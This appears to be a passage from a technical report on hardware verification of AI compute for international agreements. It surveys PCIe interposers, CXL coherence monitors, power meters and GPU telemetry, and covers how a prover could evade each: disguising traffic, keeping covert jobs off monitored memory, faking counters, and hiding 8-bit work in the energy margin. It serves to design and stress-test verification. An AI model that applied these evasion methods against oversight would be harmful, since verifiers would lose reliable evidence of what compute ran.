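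The copies lacked dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, and settings that matter only in training, such as the learning rate. Inference doesn't use either, so they left no trace.

In *DeepSniffer*, Hu, Liang and colleagues tried to recover only the structure of a network, meaning its layers and the connections between them. They used the timing of kernels, the volume of memory traffic and the addresses, but none of the data. They measured error as the number of layers that had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the result, divided by the true number of layers. The error was 4% for ResNet-34, a common image-recognition network, 6.8% for the much deeper ResNet-152, and 14.4% for NASNet, which has more complicated connections. When they added up to 30% random noise to the measurements, the average error on test networks rose from 8% to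 16%. A prover who deliberately disguises the traffic could probably increase the error more than random noise does.

DeepSniffer is weaker evidence for physical monitoring than its name suggests, because its measurements came from performance counters inside an NVIDIA K40 GPU rather than from a probe. Hu and colleagues treated the counter readings as what a probe would have recorded. The experiment shows what an observer could infer from such measurements, but not whether a device could collect them.

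Part of that information is also much harder to reach on current hardware. According to an earlier version of the work, Hu, Liang and colleagues' *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019), PCIe traffic shows when kernels start and finish and how much data moves between the CPU and GPU. Traffic on the GPU's memory bus shows how much each kernel reads and writes, and at which addresses. On the K40, this bus ran between separate chips on the card, where a probe might reach it, but on an H100 it is inside the processor's package. Even with both timing and memory volumes, Hu and colleagues misidentified about 30% of kernels when they looked at each one separately. Also considering the order of the layers cut the average error rate by about half.

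Both projects tested inference with image models on hardware that is now several generations old. The largest model Zhu and colleagues recovered is more than 4,000 times smaller than a language model with 70 billion parameters. They used one GPU on PCIe 3.0, whereas a data-centre server has more links to record, each about four times as fast. On an NVL72, most of the traffic between CPU and GPU doesn't use PCIe.

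These results also give the developer a good reason to object to an interposer, because a device that stores complete PCIe traffic while a model loads may hold a copy of the model. Recording only headers avoids this, but the verifier then loses the program code and the parameters, which were the strongest evidence on the link.

### One training step of a 70-billion-parameter model

An example training job shows which traffic each interposer catches. Suppose 16 servers like the DGX H100 train one model with 70 billion parameters, and each server processes a million tokens per step. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 140 GB, which is too much for one GPU. Each server therefore splits a copy across its eight GPUs, with 17.5 GB on each.

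The step starts when each server receives 4 MB of tokens from storage. The tokens pass through host memory and then over PCIe to the GPUs. If the CPU sends every GPU a full copy, the PCIe traffic totals 32 MB, which is still very little for these links.

The GPUs then do the arithmetic, which takes about 53 seconds at peak speed. In one common arrangement, they split every layer between them and combine their partial results four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. If the model has 80 layers and represents each token by 8,192 two-byte numbers, each exchange involves 16.4 GB of results, and each GPU sends about 1.75 times that amount. Over the 320 exchanges in one step, each GPU sends roughly 9 TB over NVLink, which a PCIe interposer does not record.

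At the end of the step, each server has 140 GB of gradients, and the servers combine them in two rounds. In the first, each server sends fifteen-sixteenths of its gradients and receives what it needs to update one-sixteenth of the model. In the second, the servers pass the updated parameters around until every server has the whole model. Each server sends about 131 GB per round, or 262 GB in total, and receives the same amount. Spread over eight network cards at 50 GB/s each, this takes at least 0.66 seconds.

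These 262 GB can bypass the CPU and host memory, because the network card can read the gradients straight from the GPU's memory through the PCIe switch. An interposer on one GPU's own link records about 33 GB in each direction, but an interposer between the switch and the CPU records almost nothing. *IOTLB-SC* (Tiemann, Weissman and colleagues, 2023) notes that PCIe switches can enforce access rules for transfers between devices. An operator can set these rules to send the traffic through the CPU instead, so that the interposer between the switch and the CPU records it too, but training would probably run more slowly.

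A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state that lets the job resume after a failure. With Adam, a widely used training method, it usually takes 12 bytes per parameter: a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages. The total is 840 GB, or 52.5 GB per server if the servers split it evenly. Each server's share usually goes from the GPUs to host memory and then to storage, which takes about a second over one 50 GB/s card. If the developer saves once an hour, this burst of traffic appears about every 68 steps at peak speed.

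The amounts below are per server unless the table gives another unit.

| Data | Amount | Interposer on the GPUs' own PCIe links | Interposer between PCIe switch and CPU | Interposers on host memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 4–32 MB per step | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partial results | About 9 TB per GPU per step | No, they use NVLink | No | No |
| Gradients and updated parameters | 262 GB each way per step | Yes | No, if they go directly to the network card | No, if they go directly to the network card |
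| Checkpoint | 52.5 GB per save | Yes | Yes, if it goes through host memory | Yes, if it goes through host memory |

A verifier who can fit interposers in only one position should choose the GPUs' own links for this job. Each server then needs eight interposers with the special connector that the DGX H100 uses.

### How readings go wrong

The simplest error occurs when the analyser's buffer fills up. The analyser that Zhu and colleagues used could hold 8 GB, with 4 GB for each direction. An image model of about 500 MB was too large for it, because loading and running the model sent slightly more than 4 GB of traffic to the GPU. They mention a larger analyser with a 64 GB buffer, but at PCIe 5.0's full speed that would fill in about one second, even if it recorded only one direction.

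A PCIe device that receives a damaged packet can have it sent again, but an interposer cannot do this when it fails to record a packet that arrived safely at the GPU. Packets have sequence numbers, so a short gap in the recording is detectable. The verifier should record the gap as time without observation, because the prover may have deliberately caused the interposer to overflow.

A missing packet can make other packets hard to interpret. If a request is missing, the interposer has the data from the reply but not its address. Replies to different requests often arrive out of order, and the reply to one request may come in several pieces. Zhu and colleagues found that packets from one command could also appear in the middle of another, which made large transfers harder to reassemble.

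Addresses are another source of error. Tiemann and colleagues describe the IOMMU, a unit between PCIe devices and main memory that translates the addresses devices use into physical ones. With 4 KB pages, translation leaves only the lowest 12 bits of an address unchanged, so a transfer can have one address on the PCIe link and another in memory. The memory controller then spreads neighbouring addresses across channels and banks, so an interposer on one channel records scattered pieces of a file. Many controllers also scramble the data to reduce electrical noise, so the recorded bits may differ from those the program wrote.

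The verifier could learn the memory controller's scheme by buying an identical server and writing known patterns to it. The operating system's page tables are harder to learn because they change whenever programs start, stop or request memory. HMTT solved this with its patch, but in a monitored data centre the prover controls the operating system and could report false tables.

Even a complete recording with correct addresses may be hard to interpret. A block of 16-bit numbers could be gradients, parameters or data from a scientific simulation, and the PCIe header doesn't identify which. Zhu and colleagues could recognise layers because most developers use NVIDIA's ready-made kernels, whose code stays fairly stable. They needed separate reference data for each GPU, and a software change can require new data too. A large AI developer may write its own kernels, merge several layers into one,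 or use its own number format. The verifier would then have the exact code that ran on the GPU, but would need to reverse-engineer it or ask the developer to explain it.

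## Watching memory through a cache-coherent link

A card in an ordinary slot can get some of the information that an interposer would record. A CPU already sends out notices before it changes data that other parts of the machine have copied. A card that uses a cache-coherent protocol can copy pieces of host memory and wait for those notices.

### Why the CPU sends notices

Main memory is slow compared with a processor core, so each core keeps copies of recently used data in its own caches, in 64-byte blocks called lines. If two cores have copies of the same line and one writes to it, the other could go on using the old value. Cache coherence is the set of rules that prevents this.

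Most CPUs use some version of MESI, which takes its name from the four states that a line can have in a given cache:

- Modified: this cache has the only valid copy and has changed it, so main memory is out of date.
- Exclusive: this cache has the only cached copy, and it matches main memory.
- Shared: other caches may have copies too, and nobody may write to them.
- Invalid: this cache has no usable copy.

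Before a core writes to a shared line, all other caches must invalidate their copies. Early multiprocessor servers handled this by snooping: every cache monitored every request on a common bus. IBM's MemorIES board could snoop on the bus too. With dozens of cores, these broadcasts use too much bandwidth. *C3* (Lefort, Schall and colleagues) describes the design that scales better: a directory records which caches hold each line, and messages, still called snoops, go only to those caches. A snoop filter does the same job but covers only lines that some cache currently holds.

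A verifier's monitor on the old bus received all traffic, but on a current server it receives a message about a cache line only if the directory or filter lists the monitor as a holder of that line.

### What CXL adds to PCIe

An ordinary PCIe card can read and write host memory, but it can't keep a copy that the CPU will help it keep up to date. Compute Express Link (CXL), which dates from 2019, removes this limit. CXL cards use PCIe slots and wiring. Das Sharma, Blankenship and Berger (2023), in *An Introduction to the Compute Express Link (CXL) Interconnect*, describe three protocols that take turns on the same wires:

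- CXL.io is essentially PCIe. It handles set-up and ordinary transfers, and every CXL device must support it.
- CXL.cache lets a device keep copies of host memory in its own cache.
- CXL.mem lets the CPU use memory on the device as if it were part of host memory.

The standard defines three types of device by the protocols they use.

| Type | Protocols | Typical device | What it could observe as a monitor |
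|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CXL.io, CXL.cache | Network card | Writes to lines of host memory that it holds |
| 2 | All three | Accelerator with its own memory | The same, plus the CPU's accesses to the device's memory |
| 3 | CXL.io, CXL.mem | Memory expander | Accesses that reach the memory it hosts |

CXL.cache puts nearly all the bookkeeping on the host (the CPU and its coherence logic). The device exchanges messages only with the host, never with another cache. *Cohet* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) places the device's cache at the same level as a core's private second-level cache, and both connect to the large last-level cache that the cores share. In the paper's measurements, fetching one line at a time took 68% less time over CXL.cache than with an ordinary PCIe-style transfer. This is useful for a monitor, which would mostly fetch single lines.

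### One line, step by step

Suppose we want a monitoring card to track one line of host memory. The message names below are from *Formalising CXL Cache Coherence* (Tan, Donaldson and Wickerson, 2025).

1. The device sends RdShared, a request for a copy that it may read. The host returns the 64 bytes and a GO ("global observation") message that grants the shared state. The host's snoop filter now lists the device as a holder.
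2. A CPU core needs to write to the line. The host finds the device in the filter and sends it SnpInv, a snoop that tells it to invalidate its copy.
3. The device marks the line invalid and replies with RspIHitSE, which means that it had a shared or exclusive copy and has given it up.
4. The core writes. The new value is now in the core's cache in the modified state, while main memory still has the old one.
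5. The core writes to the line again, perhaps thousands of times. The device has no copy, so it receives nothing.
6. The device sends RdShared again. The host gets the current value from the core's cache and passes it on. The core and the device now both have shared copies, so the next write will cause another snoop.

The snoop in step 2 contains an address but no new data, and it doesn't identify the program or device that made the write. The monitoring device has to make the second request to get the new data. However, the snoop arrives earlier than a record from an interposer on the memory module, which records nothing until the core's cache writes the line back to main memory. That may happen much later.

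The device cannot count writes reliably. Das Sharma and colleagues estimate that a device needs about 170 nanoseconds to read host memory over CXL, and a core can write to its own cache hundreds of times in that time. If the line changes and then changes back before the device's second request, the device gets the original content, and the snoop is its only evidence that anything happened.

Even the snoop is weak evidence that the data changed, because it shows only that the host withdrew the device's copy. The core may have obtained permission to write and then not used it, or written the value already there. The host may also withdraw a copy to free an entry in a full snoop filter.

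This device isn't strictly passive either. It sends requests, takes up entries in the host's snoop filter, and has to reply before a core can write to a cache line the device holds. The CXL specification sets a target of 50 nanoseconds for the reply, a delay few programs would notice, but a device that stops replying could stall a core or crash the server.

### How far the protocol itself is reliable

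The monitor has to follow the protocol correctly to avoid disturbing the server and to produce a trustworthy record. Tan and colleagues translated the English text of the CXL.cache standard into a formal model with 68 rules for how the system can change state. They used a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to show that when one device may write to a cache line, no other device may read or write it. The proof took about 12 person-months.

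One of their tests shows how a monitor could fail unnoticed. A device asks for a shared copy of a line, and the host sends it the data and permission. Another device then asks to write to that line, so the host sends the first device a snoop. The standard forbids the snoop to overtake the permission. Without that rule, the first device could receive the snoop before it had a copy, reply that it had nothing, and then accept the late permission. It would now hold an old copy that the host did not know about. A monitor with this fault would report that the line had not changed, and it would receive no snoop when the line changed again.

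The proof covers a simplified system with two devices and one memory location. It leaves out transmission errors and several kinds of request, including RdCurr, which reads the current value without keeping a copy. It doesn't show that a read always returns the latest value, which the team left for future work. It also assumes that devices report their own state truthfully, so it doesn't cover a device that has been tampered with.

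The team also found five places where the text of the standard could be improved. The consortium behind CXL had agreed to fixes for four of them by the time the paper came out. One unclear rule concerned how many snoops the host may have pending for a cache line at once. Two companies could interpret a rule like that differently, so the verifier should test a monitor with the exact CPU it will connect to.

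### One line in two million

A device cache of 1 MiB holds 16,384 lines of 64 bytes. The host memory of a DGX H100, at 2 TiB, has about 34 billion lines, so the device can follow about one line in two million.

A larger cache on the device doesn't necessarily help. The host needs a snoop filter entry for every line the device holds, and Das Sharma and colleagues point out that the filter's size limits how much the device may cache. CXL 3.0 allows up to 16 caching devices on one CPU port, but 16 devices of this size would together track only one line in 131,072.

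Whether this is enough depends on what the verifier wants to detect. In the 70-billion-parameter training job from the previous section, each server saves 52.5 GB at every checkpoint, which fills about 2.4% of host memory if it is all held there at once. A device holding 16,384 randomly chosen lines would then receive snoops for about 390 of them within a few seconds at each checkpoint, which would be hard to miss. By rereading those lines, the device would also get about 25 kB of the checkpoint's content. The GPUs write this data over PCIe, but the host keeps such writes consistent with the caches, so they should cause snoops too.

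A batch of training text is much harder to detect. A 4 MB batch has about a 3% chance of touching any of the lines that the device holds. The software probably reuses the same buffer for each batch, so the device would receive a snoop either for nearly every batch or for none.

The verifier could do far better by choosing the lines deliberately. The commands that the CPU leaves in host memory for a GPU are a good candidate, because they may be small enough to fit in the device's cache. Each new group of commands would then cause snoops, and the device could read the commands themselves. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the verifier would need to know where the commands are, which the prover's driver decides and can change. As with PCIe traffic, CUDA Graphs would reduce the number of commands.

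The device could instead read all of host memory in sequence. At the 56.6 GB/s that Das Sharma and colleagues calculate for a 16-lane link, one pass over 2 TiB takes about 39 seconds and uses a tenth of the two CPUs' combined memory bandwidth. This covers every address but misses anything that appears and disappears between passes. A sensible design might combine the two methods, using slow passes to find interesting regions and cached copies to follow them. The prover could still move its data between passes.

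### What a bachelor's thesis found with a real device

No published device seems to use coherence messages to attest AI workloads. The closest experiment is in *Analyzing the security implications of the CXL.cache protocol*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Lübeck. Dörfling (2025) investigated whether one cloud customer could use a CXL device to spy on another. The device was an Intel FPGA card in a server with a 16-core Intel Xeon.

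The main experiment measured how long the device took to read a line. Dörfling first put the line in one of four conditions: only in main memory, unchanged in a core's first-level cache, changed in that cache, or in the shared last-level cache. The device then read it with RdCurr and counted the clock cycles. After two million repetitions of each condition, the read times differed clearly between the first-level cache, the last-level cache and main memory, and were shortest for the last-level cache.

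A single read took about the same time whether the core had changed the line or not. But when the device read the same line repeatedly, reads after the first slowed down only if the line was unchanged, and they then took even longer than reads from main memory. Dörfling couldn't explain this and suspected a flaw in Intel's FPGA design. Until someone finds the cause, a verifier shouldn't rely on this difference, because it might vanish on other hardware.

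Access times could help the device detect reads. Holding a shared copy of a line doesn't, because the device receives no message when the CPU merely reads that line. A quick reply to a RdCurr request suggests that some part of the machine used the line recently, but the reply time doesn't identify which program used it. The CPU may also have loaded the line into its cache in advance and never needed it.

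Dörfling also proposed a way to detect both reads and writes. The device takes ownership of a line, so the CPU has to send a snoop before it can read or write that line. The snoop is normally SnpData for a read and SnpInv for a write. This would be the most informative way to watch a line, but it would delay the CPU's first read as well as its first write. Dörfling didn't test it, because Intel's design handles snoops inside a module that doesn't pass them on to the user's circuits, and changing that module would have taken more time than the thesis allowed.

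Intel shares the module's user guide only under a non-disclosure agreement and encrypts its source code. Dörfling got around the encryption to find out which requests the module actually sent. A team building a monitor would face the same obstacle, so it would need Intel's help or its own CXL controller. In either case, a verifier would want to inspect the controller, because any mistake in it would affect the evidence.

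Some of the thesis's results give the operator good reasons to refuse such a card. CXL.cache requests use physical memory addresses and bypass the IOMMU, which normally restricts what a PCIe device can reach. Dörfling's card could read arbitrary host memory even with the IOMMU in its strictest mode, and it could write into the CPU's last-level cache. The host has a trust setting that can block these requests, but it applies to all CXL devices together and cannot limit one card to one region. When Dörfling tried to read an address that belonged to another device's settings, the server shut down with no error in the system log.

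The prover may also be able to find out which lines the device is following. In one test, the device repeatedly took a line away from a program, and the CPU's built-in event counters showed the program's extra cache misses. Shared copies would disturb the program less, but the prover could probably still time its own writes to see which lines were slower, then keep its secret work off those lines.

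### Memory devices that count accesses

A CXL memory device contains the memory it monitors, so every access that the CPU's caches don't handle has to reach it. It can record reads as easily as writes, without needing copies or snoop filter entries. Its coverage of its own memory is nearly complete, but it can't monitor anything else.

Several research groups have built counters into such devices, mostly to help the operating system decide which data belong in fast memory. *Hardware-Assisted Memory Bandwidth Management for CXL-based Memory Devices* (Kämmerer, 2025), a master's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, summarises this work. Sun and colleagues added counters to an FPGA device for each page and each word of memory, and Zhou and colleagues built another device with counters for each page. Petrucci and colleagues had the device log page accesses, and this identified heavily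 used pages better than the CPU's own sampling did.

Counters need far less space than a log. A 64 GiB device has about 16.8 million pages of 4 KB, so one four-byte counter per page comes to 67 MB. If the verifier saved all the counters once a minute, they would take up about 97 GB a day. A log with eight bytes for each access could grow by 7 GB a second at full speed. Kämmerer likewise doubts that sending and processing full logs is worth the overhead. But counters lose the order of events within each minute, so they could show a burst of writes during a checkpoint but not which part the server wrote first.

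Neither method identifies which program made an access, and counters for each page cannot separate two programs that share a page. To measure how much of the device's bandwidth each program used, Kämmerer gave the same memory several address ranges, one for each group of programs, and combined the device's counts with samples from the CPU. This worked well enough to cut memory delays under load by about 30%, but it required changes to the Linux kernel. The prover could tamper with these changes, as it could with HMTT's patch, and put a covert job in the wrong group.

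A bigger problem is that the prover's operating system also decides which data go into the device's memory, so it can keep a covert job in the ordinary memory modules. The verifier could demand that the server use CXL devices for most of its host memory, though this would slow memory access. Wang, Mahar and colleagues (2024), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Programming and Optimizing Cache Coherent Heterogeneous Systems*, measured delays of 200–300 nanoseconds for memory expanders with purpose-built chips and around 400 for an FPGA version. Across the devices they tested, CXL memory took roughly 50% to 300% longer to respond than ordinary modules. A training server might tolerate this, because it uses host memory lightly.

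The developer could also object, as with a complete PCIe recording, that the device holds the actual data.

CXL 3.0 adds a kind of device memory that would give a monitor more detail. The device keeps a directory of the lines that the CPU has cached, and each CPU request shows whether it is for read-only or write access. The device can also make the CPU return a line's current content. Such a device could in principle serve several servers and record which of them holds each line. Lefort and colleagues knew of no hardware platform that supported such coherent sharing between servers.

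### Accelerators that share memory with the CPU

The H100s in a DGX H100 don't keep coherent copies of host memory. Some newer systems put the CPU and GPU in one coherence domain, so each can cache the other's memory under common rules. Wang, Mahar and colleagues list NVIDIA's GH200 and GB200, which use NVLink-C2C, and AMD's MI300A, which uses Infinity Fabric. The Vera Rubin NVL72 also uses NVLink-C2C.

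Both links are the makers' own designs and don't use CXL, so a verifier cannot connect to them with a standard card. A CXL card might still work in another slot if the CPU supports CXL.cache, but that support varies. Wang, Mahar and colleagues found that an Intel FPGA device worked with their Intel CPUs, but their AMD CPUs failed to set it up correctly. On the MI300A, the CPU and GPU share one pool of HBM, so there are no separate host memory modules for an interposer to monitor.

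In a coherent system the CPU can read and write the GPU's memory directly. A third device on the same machine normally can't follow what the GPU does there, because coherence messages go only to caches that might hold a copy of the data. When a GPU reads model parameters from its own HBM, and no other part of the machine has copied them, the read generates no coherence messages for the device to observe.

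Das Sharma and colleagues describe how a CXL accelerator can record which lines of its memory the CPU may have cached. If the CPU has no copy of a line, the line is in "device bias" and the accelerator can use it without contacting the host. If the CPU has a copy, the accelerator sends the host a request to withdraw it, and the messages pass between those two. A third device would receive a snoop only if it also held a copy.

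Even inside the GPU, many writes cause no invalidation messages. Lefort and colleagues explain that GPUs often use self-invalidation, in which cores discard possibly outdated copies when the program reaches a synchronisation point, rather than being notified of each write. This saves bandwidth, which matters more to a GPU than the delay on any single access.

A GPU maker could in principle design a chip that reported every HBM access to an outside device, but the link would be too slow. At 3.35 TB/s, an H100's HBM traffic is about 52 billion lines per second. If each report took just one 16-byte slot in a CXL packet, the reports would total about 840 GB/s, or 13 times what a full-width link can carry in one direction at PCIe 5.0 speed.

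## Identifying the workload from power and traffic volume

A GPU uses electricity when it reads its own memory, even if it sends no message to any other device. A verifier can measure that electricity and count the bytes on the server's links, even if the operator encrypts the links or the developer refuses to allow a device that could copy the model. These measurements contain far less information than a PCIe recording, so the verifier has to infer the type of job from their size and pattern.

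### What remains measurable

Power is the most direct of these signals, because every operation uses some energy. A fast meter records how power rises and falls within each second.

A tap can count the bytes per second on a link and record when each burst starts and ends, without reading the data. Encryption alone hides the packets' contents but not their number or timing. In the earlier 70-billion-parameter example, each server sends 262 GB to the other servers about once every 53 seconds, and 52.5 GB to storage once an hour. Training software often starts sending gradients before the GPUs have finished calculating them all, which makes the bursts longer and flatter, but they still repeat with every step. Inference traffic depends on user demand, so it tends to rise by day and fall at night.

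Measuring heat adds little to measuring power, because nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. A thermal sensor gives a delayed, blurred version of the power reading, which hides anything that happens once a second. Heat is still a useful check on the meter, because a server that gives off more heat than its metered power can explain has another power supply.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW, and notes that a load of this size doesn't identify a site as an AI data centre. To identify the workload, a verifier also needs to know how the load varies over time.

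### Why training has a regular cycle

GPUs that train one model together alternate in step between calculating and exchanging gradients, and they draw less power during the exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates this cycle with figures from published measurements. Each simulated cycle lasts between two-thirds of a second and two seconds. Calculation takes up 55–80% of the cycle, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange.

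During training, every GPU has to wait for the slowest one, so the power of the whole cluster rises and falls together. If 10,000 GPUs each vary by 100 W in step, the total varies by 1 MW. If they vary independently, most of the variation cancels out and the total varies by only about 10 kW. Inference is closer to the independent case, because serving software adds and removes users' requests at every step and separate copies of a model don't wait for each other.

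Cycle length depends on cluster size. The 16 servers in the 70-billion-parameter example take 53 seconds per step, far longer than the simulated cycles. If fifty times as many servers shared the same 16 million tokens, a step would take about one second. A verifier monitoring small clusters would have to look for slower cycles and record for longer to find them.

Real cycles also drift, for example when a chip overheats or a network link becomes congested. To follow the drift, Kimpson and colleagues cut a five-minute power recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measure how strongly the power varies at each frequency in each piece. Their program looks for a strong frequency that changes only slowly from one piece to the next. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of recordings, it found at least 96% of undisguised training runs. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found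 98% when the cycle was steady but only 23% when it drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

The meter has to take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 32% with one-second averages because each reading covered about one full cycle. A meter that only totals energy for billing would not work.

All of these results come from simulated power data. Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a large facility, and they wrote the inference part of the simulation without checking it against measurements. Sources other than training can also produce a regular cycle. On a real A100, the GPU's own power controller caused one at 0.31–0.45 cycles per second, and servers that only process prompts in bulk might cause another. Batteries between the GPUs and the meter could smooth out the training cycle, and a data centre may install them anyway to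 protect the grid. The verifier would then need a second meter on the GPUs' side of the batteries.

The best disguise in the tests escaped detection in 13% of day-long runs. In a small training experiment, it also nearly doubled the computation needed to reach the same result.

### Reading the GPU's own counters

The largest test on real hardware, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), used sensors already inside the GPU. Earlier work, including a 2022 challenge based on data from MIT's Supercloud cluster, had shown that software can distinguish machine learning from other computing when nobody hides the work. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether software can also recognise training, and whether it still can when somebody tries to prevent it.

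The data came from nine counters, read once per second through NVML, NVIDIA's management software. The hardware covered nine GPU models from four generations, ranging from a laptop GPU to servers with eight B200s. The 1,404 runs included 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as video processing, cryptocurrency mining and idling. In 421 of the training runs, the software disguised the training. A random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, classified 30-second windows as training or other work. It was tested on runs that were not used to train it.

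Rahman and Tajdari's classifier identified workloads correctly 98.2% of the time. They present this as the result for operators who hide nothing, but they calculated it from 1,396 runs, which must include most of the disguised ones. In a separate test of honest operators with unfamiliar workloads, accuracy was 97.6%. The classifier was also at least 99% accurate on each GPU model tested that was missing from its training data. That data probably included the same workloads on other GPUs, so this tests new hardware more than new software. Deliberately disguising the workload lowered accuracy, most of all when the evader could study the classifier.

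An external device could measure only some of the nine counters itself.

| Counter | Could an external device measure it? |
|---|---|
| Power draw | Yes, with a power meter |
| PCIe data sent and received (two counters) | Yes, with a device on the GPU's PCIe link |
| Temperature | Partly, from the card's surface or the exhaust air |
| Processor clock and memory clock (two counters) | Perhaps, from the radio signals that the circuits emit |
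| GPU utilisation, memory utilisation and memory in use (three counters) | No, the GPU and its driver report them |

The 98.2% accuracy applies to all nine counters together, so a verifier with only a power meter and a PCIe device can't assume the same figure. If a verifier instead reads the counters through NVML, whoever controls that software can return false values or replay old ones.

This matters less when the developer rents its GPUs, because the cloud company can read the counters itself. Rahman and Tajdari say that when the operator is the suspect, the GPU would need a protected way to read the counters, signatures on the readings, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring program.

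### A probe on the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a current probe around the power cables of one H200, so their measurements did not rely on the operator's software. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

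The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in current when the GPU updated the model's parameters. Memory speed limits this step, so the processor has less to do. Nearly all the useful variation in current was below 20,000 cycles per second, and the results barely changed when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their sampling rate of ten million samples per second by a factor of 256. The recorder could therefore be fairly cheap.

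However, every training sample in their test contained at least one complete update. In the 70-billion-parameter example, which updates the model every 53 seconds, a random five-second sample would catch an update only about one time in ten. A real monitor would have to record continuously, or at least for longer than one step. (Gargiulo and Kulp also cite the 98.2% from the counter study as a result against unfamiliar disguises. Rahman and Tajdari report lower figures for that test.)

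*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* starts from a list of permitted work. The verifier records the current while the GPU runs each declared workload, and a program learns what those recordings have in common. The program then flags any five-second window that looks different, and raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows are flagged. It needs no examples of forbidden work. In a test with a small language model, it detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the GPU was idle for all but half an hour.

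An alarm from this monitor means only that the work was undeclared. When the GPU ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time.

The method also depends heavily on the first recordings. When these came from a single session, the program flagged 29% of the same inference work on other days. If the verifier forgot to record a declared workload, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, which made the mistake obvious. Running training during the recording session caused a more serious failure, because the monitor could then accept training as normal without any sign of a fault. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recordings and later run known training jobs to check that the monitor still detects them.

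This takes a good deal of cooperation, because somebody has to declare the work, run it for the recordings and let the verifier supervise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly concludes that classifying work from power use is likely to be difficult against a state that wants to cheat, but may be feasible if the verifier gets temporary access to the code and can make labelled recordings.

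### How much work a power reading can hide

A verifier who cannot identify a job may still be able to limit its size. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared work could run on a GPU without making its energy use suspicious. Kimpson and colleagues start from an external meter because, they note, counters that a dishonest operator cannot alter don't exist yet.

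The calculation assumes that nobody can forge the meter's readings and that random errors in them average out. It also assumes that the declared work really ran. A meter cannot confirm this, so the verifier would have to check it another way, such as by re-executing the work.

The basic equation is

*P* = *rF* + *P*₀

where *P* is the power, *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy per operation, and *P*₀ is the power that the machine uses for everything else. If *r* and *P*₀ were fixed, the verifier could simply solve for *F*. But *r* depends on the number format, the values in the calculation, how far the data have to travel, and the chip's voltage. On an A100, the same type of matrix calculation cost between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. A given reading could therefore mean a little expensive work or about 25 times as much cheap work.

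To find the limit, let *D* be the number of declared operations over some period and *X* the number of covert ones. Their energy costs per operation are *d* and *x*, and *B* is the energy used for everything else. The total energy is

*E* = *dD* + *xX* + *B*

The verifier has to accept any total that honest work could have produced, up to *d*ₘₐₓ*D* + *B*ₘₐₓ. The prover can hide the most if the declared work and everything else actually cost as little as possible, because the covert work can then use the difference. It also helps if the covert operations are cheap. This gives

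*X* ≤ [(*d*ₘₐₓ − *d*ₘᵢₙ)*D* + *B*ₘₐₓ − *B*ₘᵢₙ] / *x*ₘᵢₙ

The covert work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The bound, β, is the smaller of these two limits. Kimpson and colleagues express it as a fraction of what the GPU could do in the whole period at full speed in the declared number format.

Declared work with 16-bit numbers had a measured energy use of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. The covert work that needed the least energy used 8-bit numbers and took 0.51 picojoules per operation. The GPU's other power use was uncertain by 41.2 W. If the declared work takes up a fraction *u* of the GPU's capacity, the energy limit on covert work is about 2.14*u* + 0.26 times the GPU's maximum 16-bit rate. The time limit, in the same units, is 2(1 − *u*), because an A100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Both limits equal 1.16 when *u* is 0.42.

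If the operator declares that a GPU was 42% busy, the meter can't rule out hidden work totalling more operations than the GPU could have done with 16-bit numbers in the entire period. This bound is deliberately pessimistic because it combines all the conditions that favour the prover, and possibly no real job could meet them all at once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also ran an honest job and a job with hidden work that used almost the same energy. The hidden work reached 0.41 of the GPU's capacity, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and the pessimistic bound of 1.16.

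The bound falls if the verifier knows more. Each row below adds a condition to those above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Bound |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-execution at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Covert operations cost at least as much as those in a real language-model layer | 0.071 |
| The GPU was warm and in use throughout | 0.059 |

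On one GPU, 0.059 is about 42 hours in a 30-day month. Reaching that figure is difficult because re-execution without the clock speed leaves the bound at about 1, and nobody can yet deploy a trustworthy way to observe the clock from outside. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might be able to observe it. The third condition is an assumption about the prover's aims, based on two versions of a single model layer, and the verifier cannot check it with a meter.

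The numbers may also be too favourable to the verifier. They come from the energy counter inside the A100, whereas an external meter would also pick up power-supply losses and changes in cooling. The team couldn't control the clock, and a prover who can could hide more work. The team doesn't extend the bound to a whole facility.

### What a meter can still rule out

Low power readings are more useful than high ones. If an operator declares that an A100 is idle and its power stays within the range that Kimpson and colleagues measured for idle cards, the 41.2 W of uncertainty could still support some covert work. That work could equal about 5% of the GPU's 16-bit capacity if it uses as much energy per operation as their language-model layer. The operator could run small jobs within this margin, but a month of such readings would rule out a large training run on that GPU.

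A building's power draw also limits how many chips it can run at full power. If 10,000 H100s need about 10 MW, a site that never draws more than 1 MW cannot run more than about 1,000 of them at full power. The meters have to cover every supply, including on-site generators. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that an operator can produce its own electricity to avoid notice.

When accounting for chip-hours, the verifier can also set aside the days when the meter shows that a server was idle and concentrate the more demanding checks on the rest.

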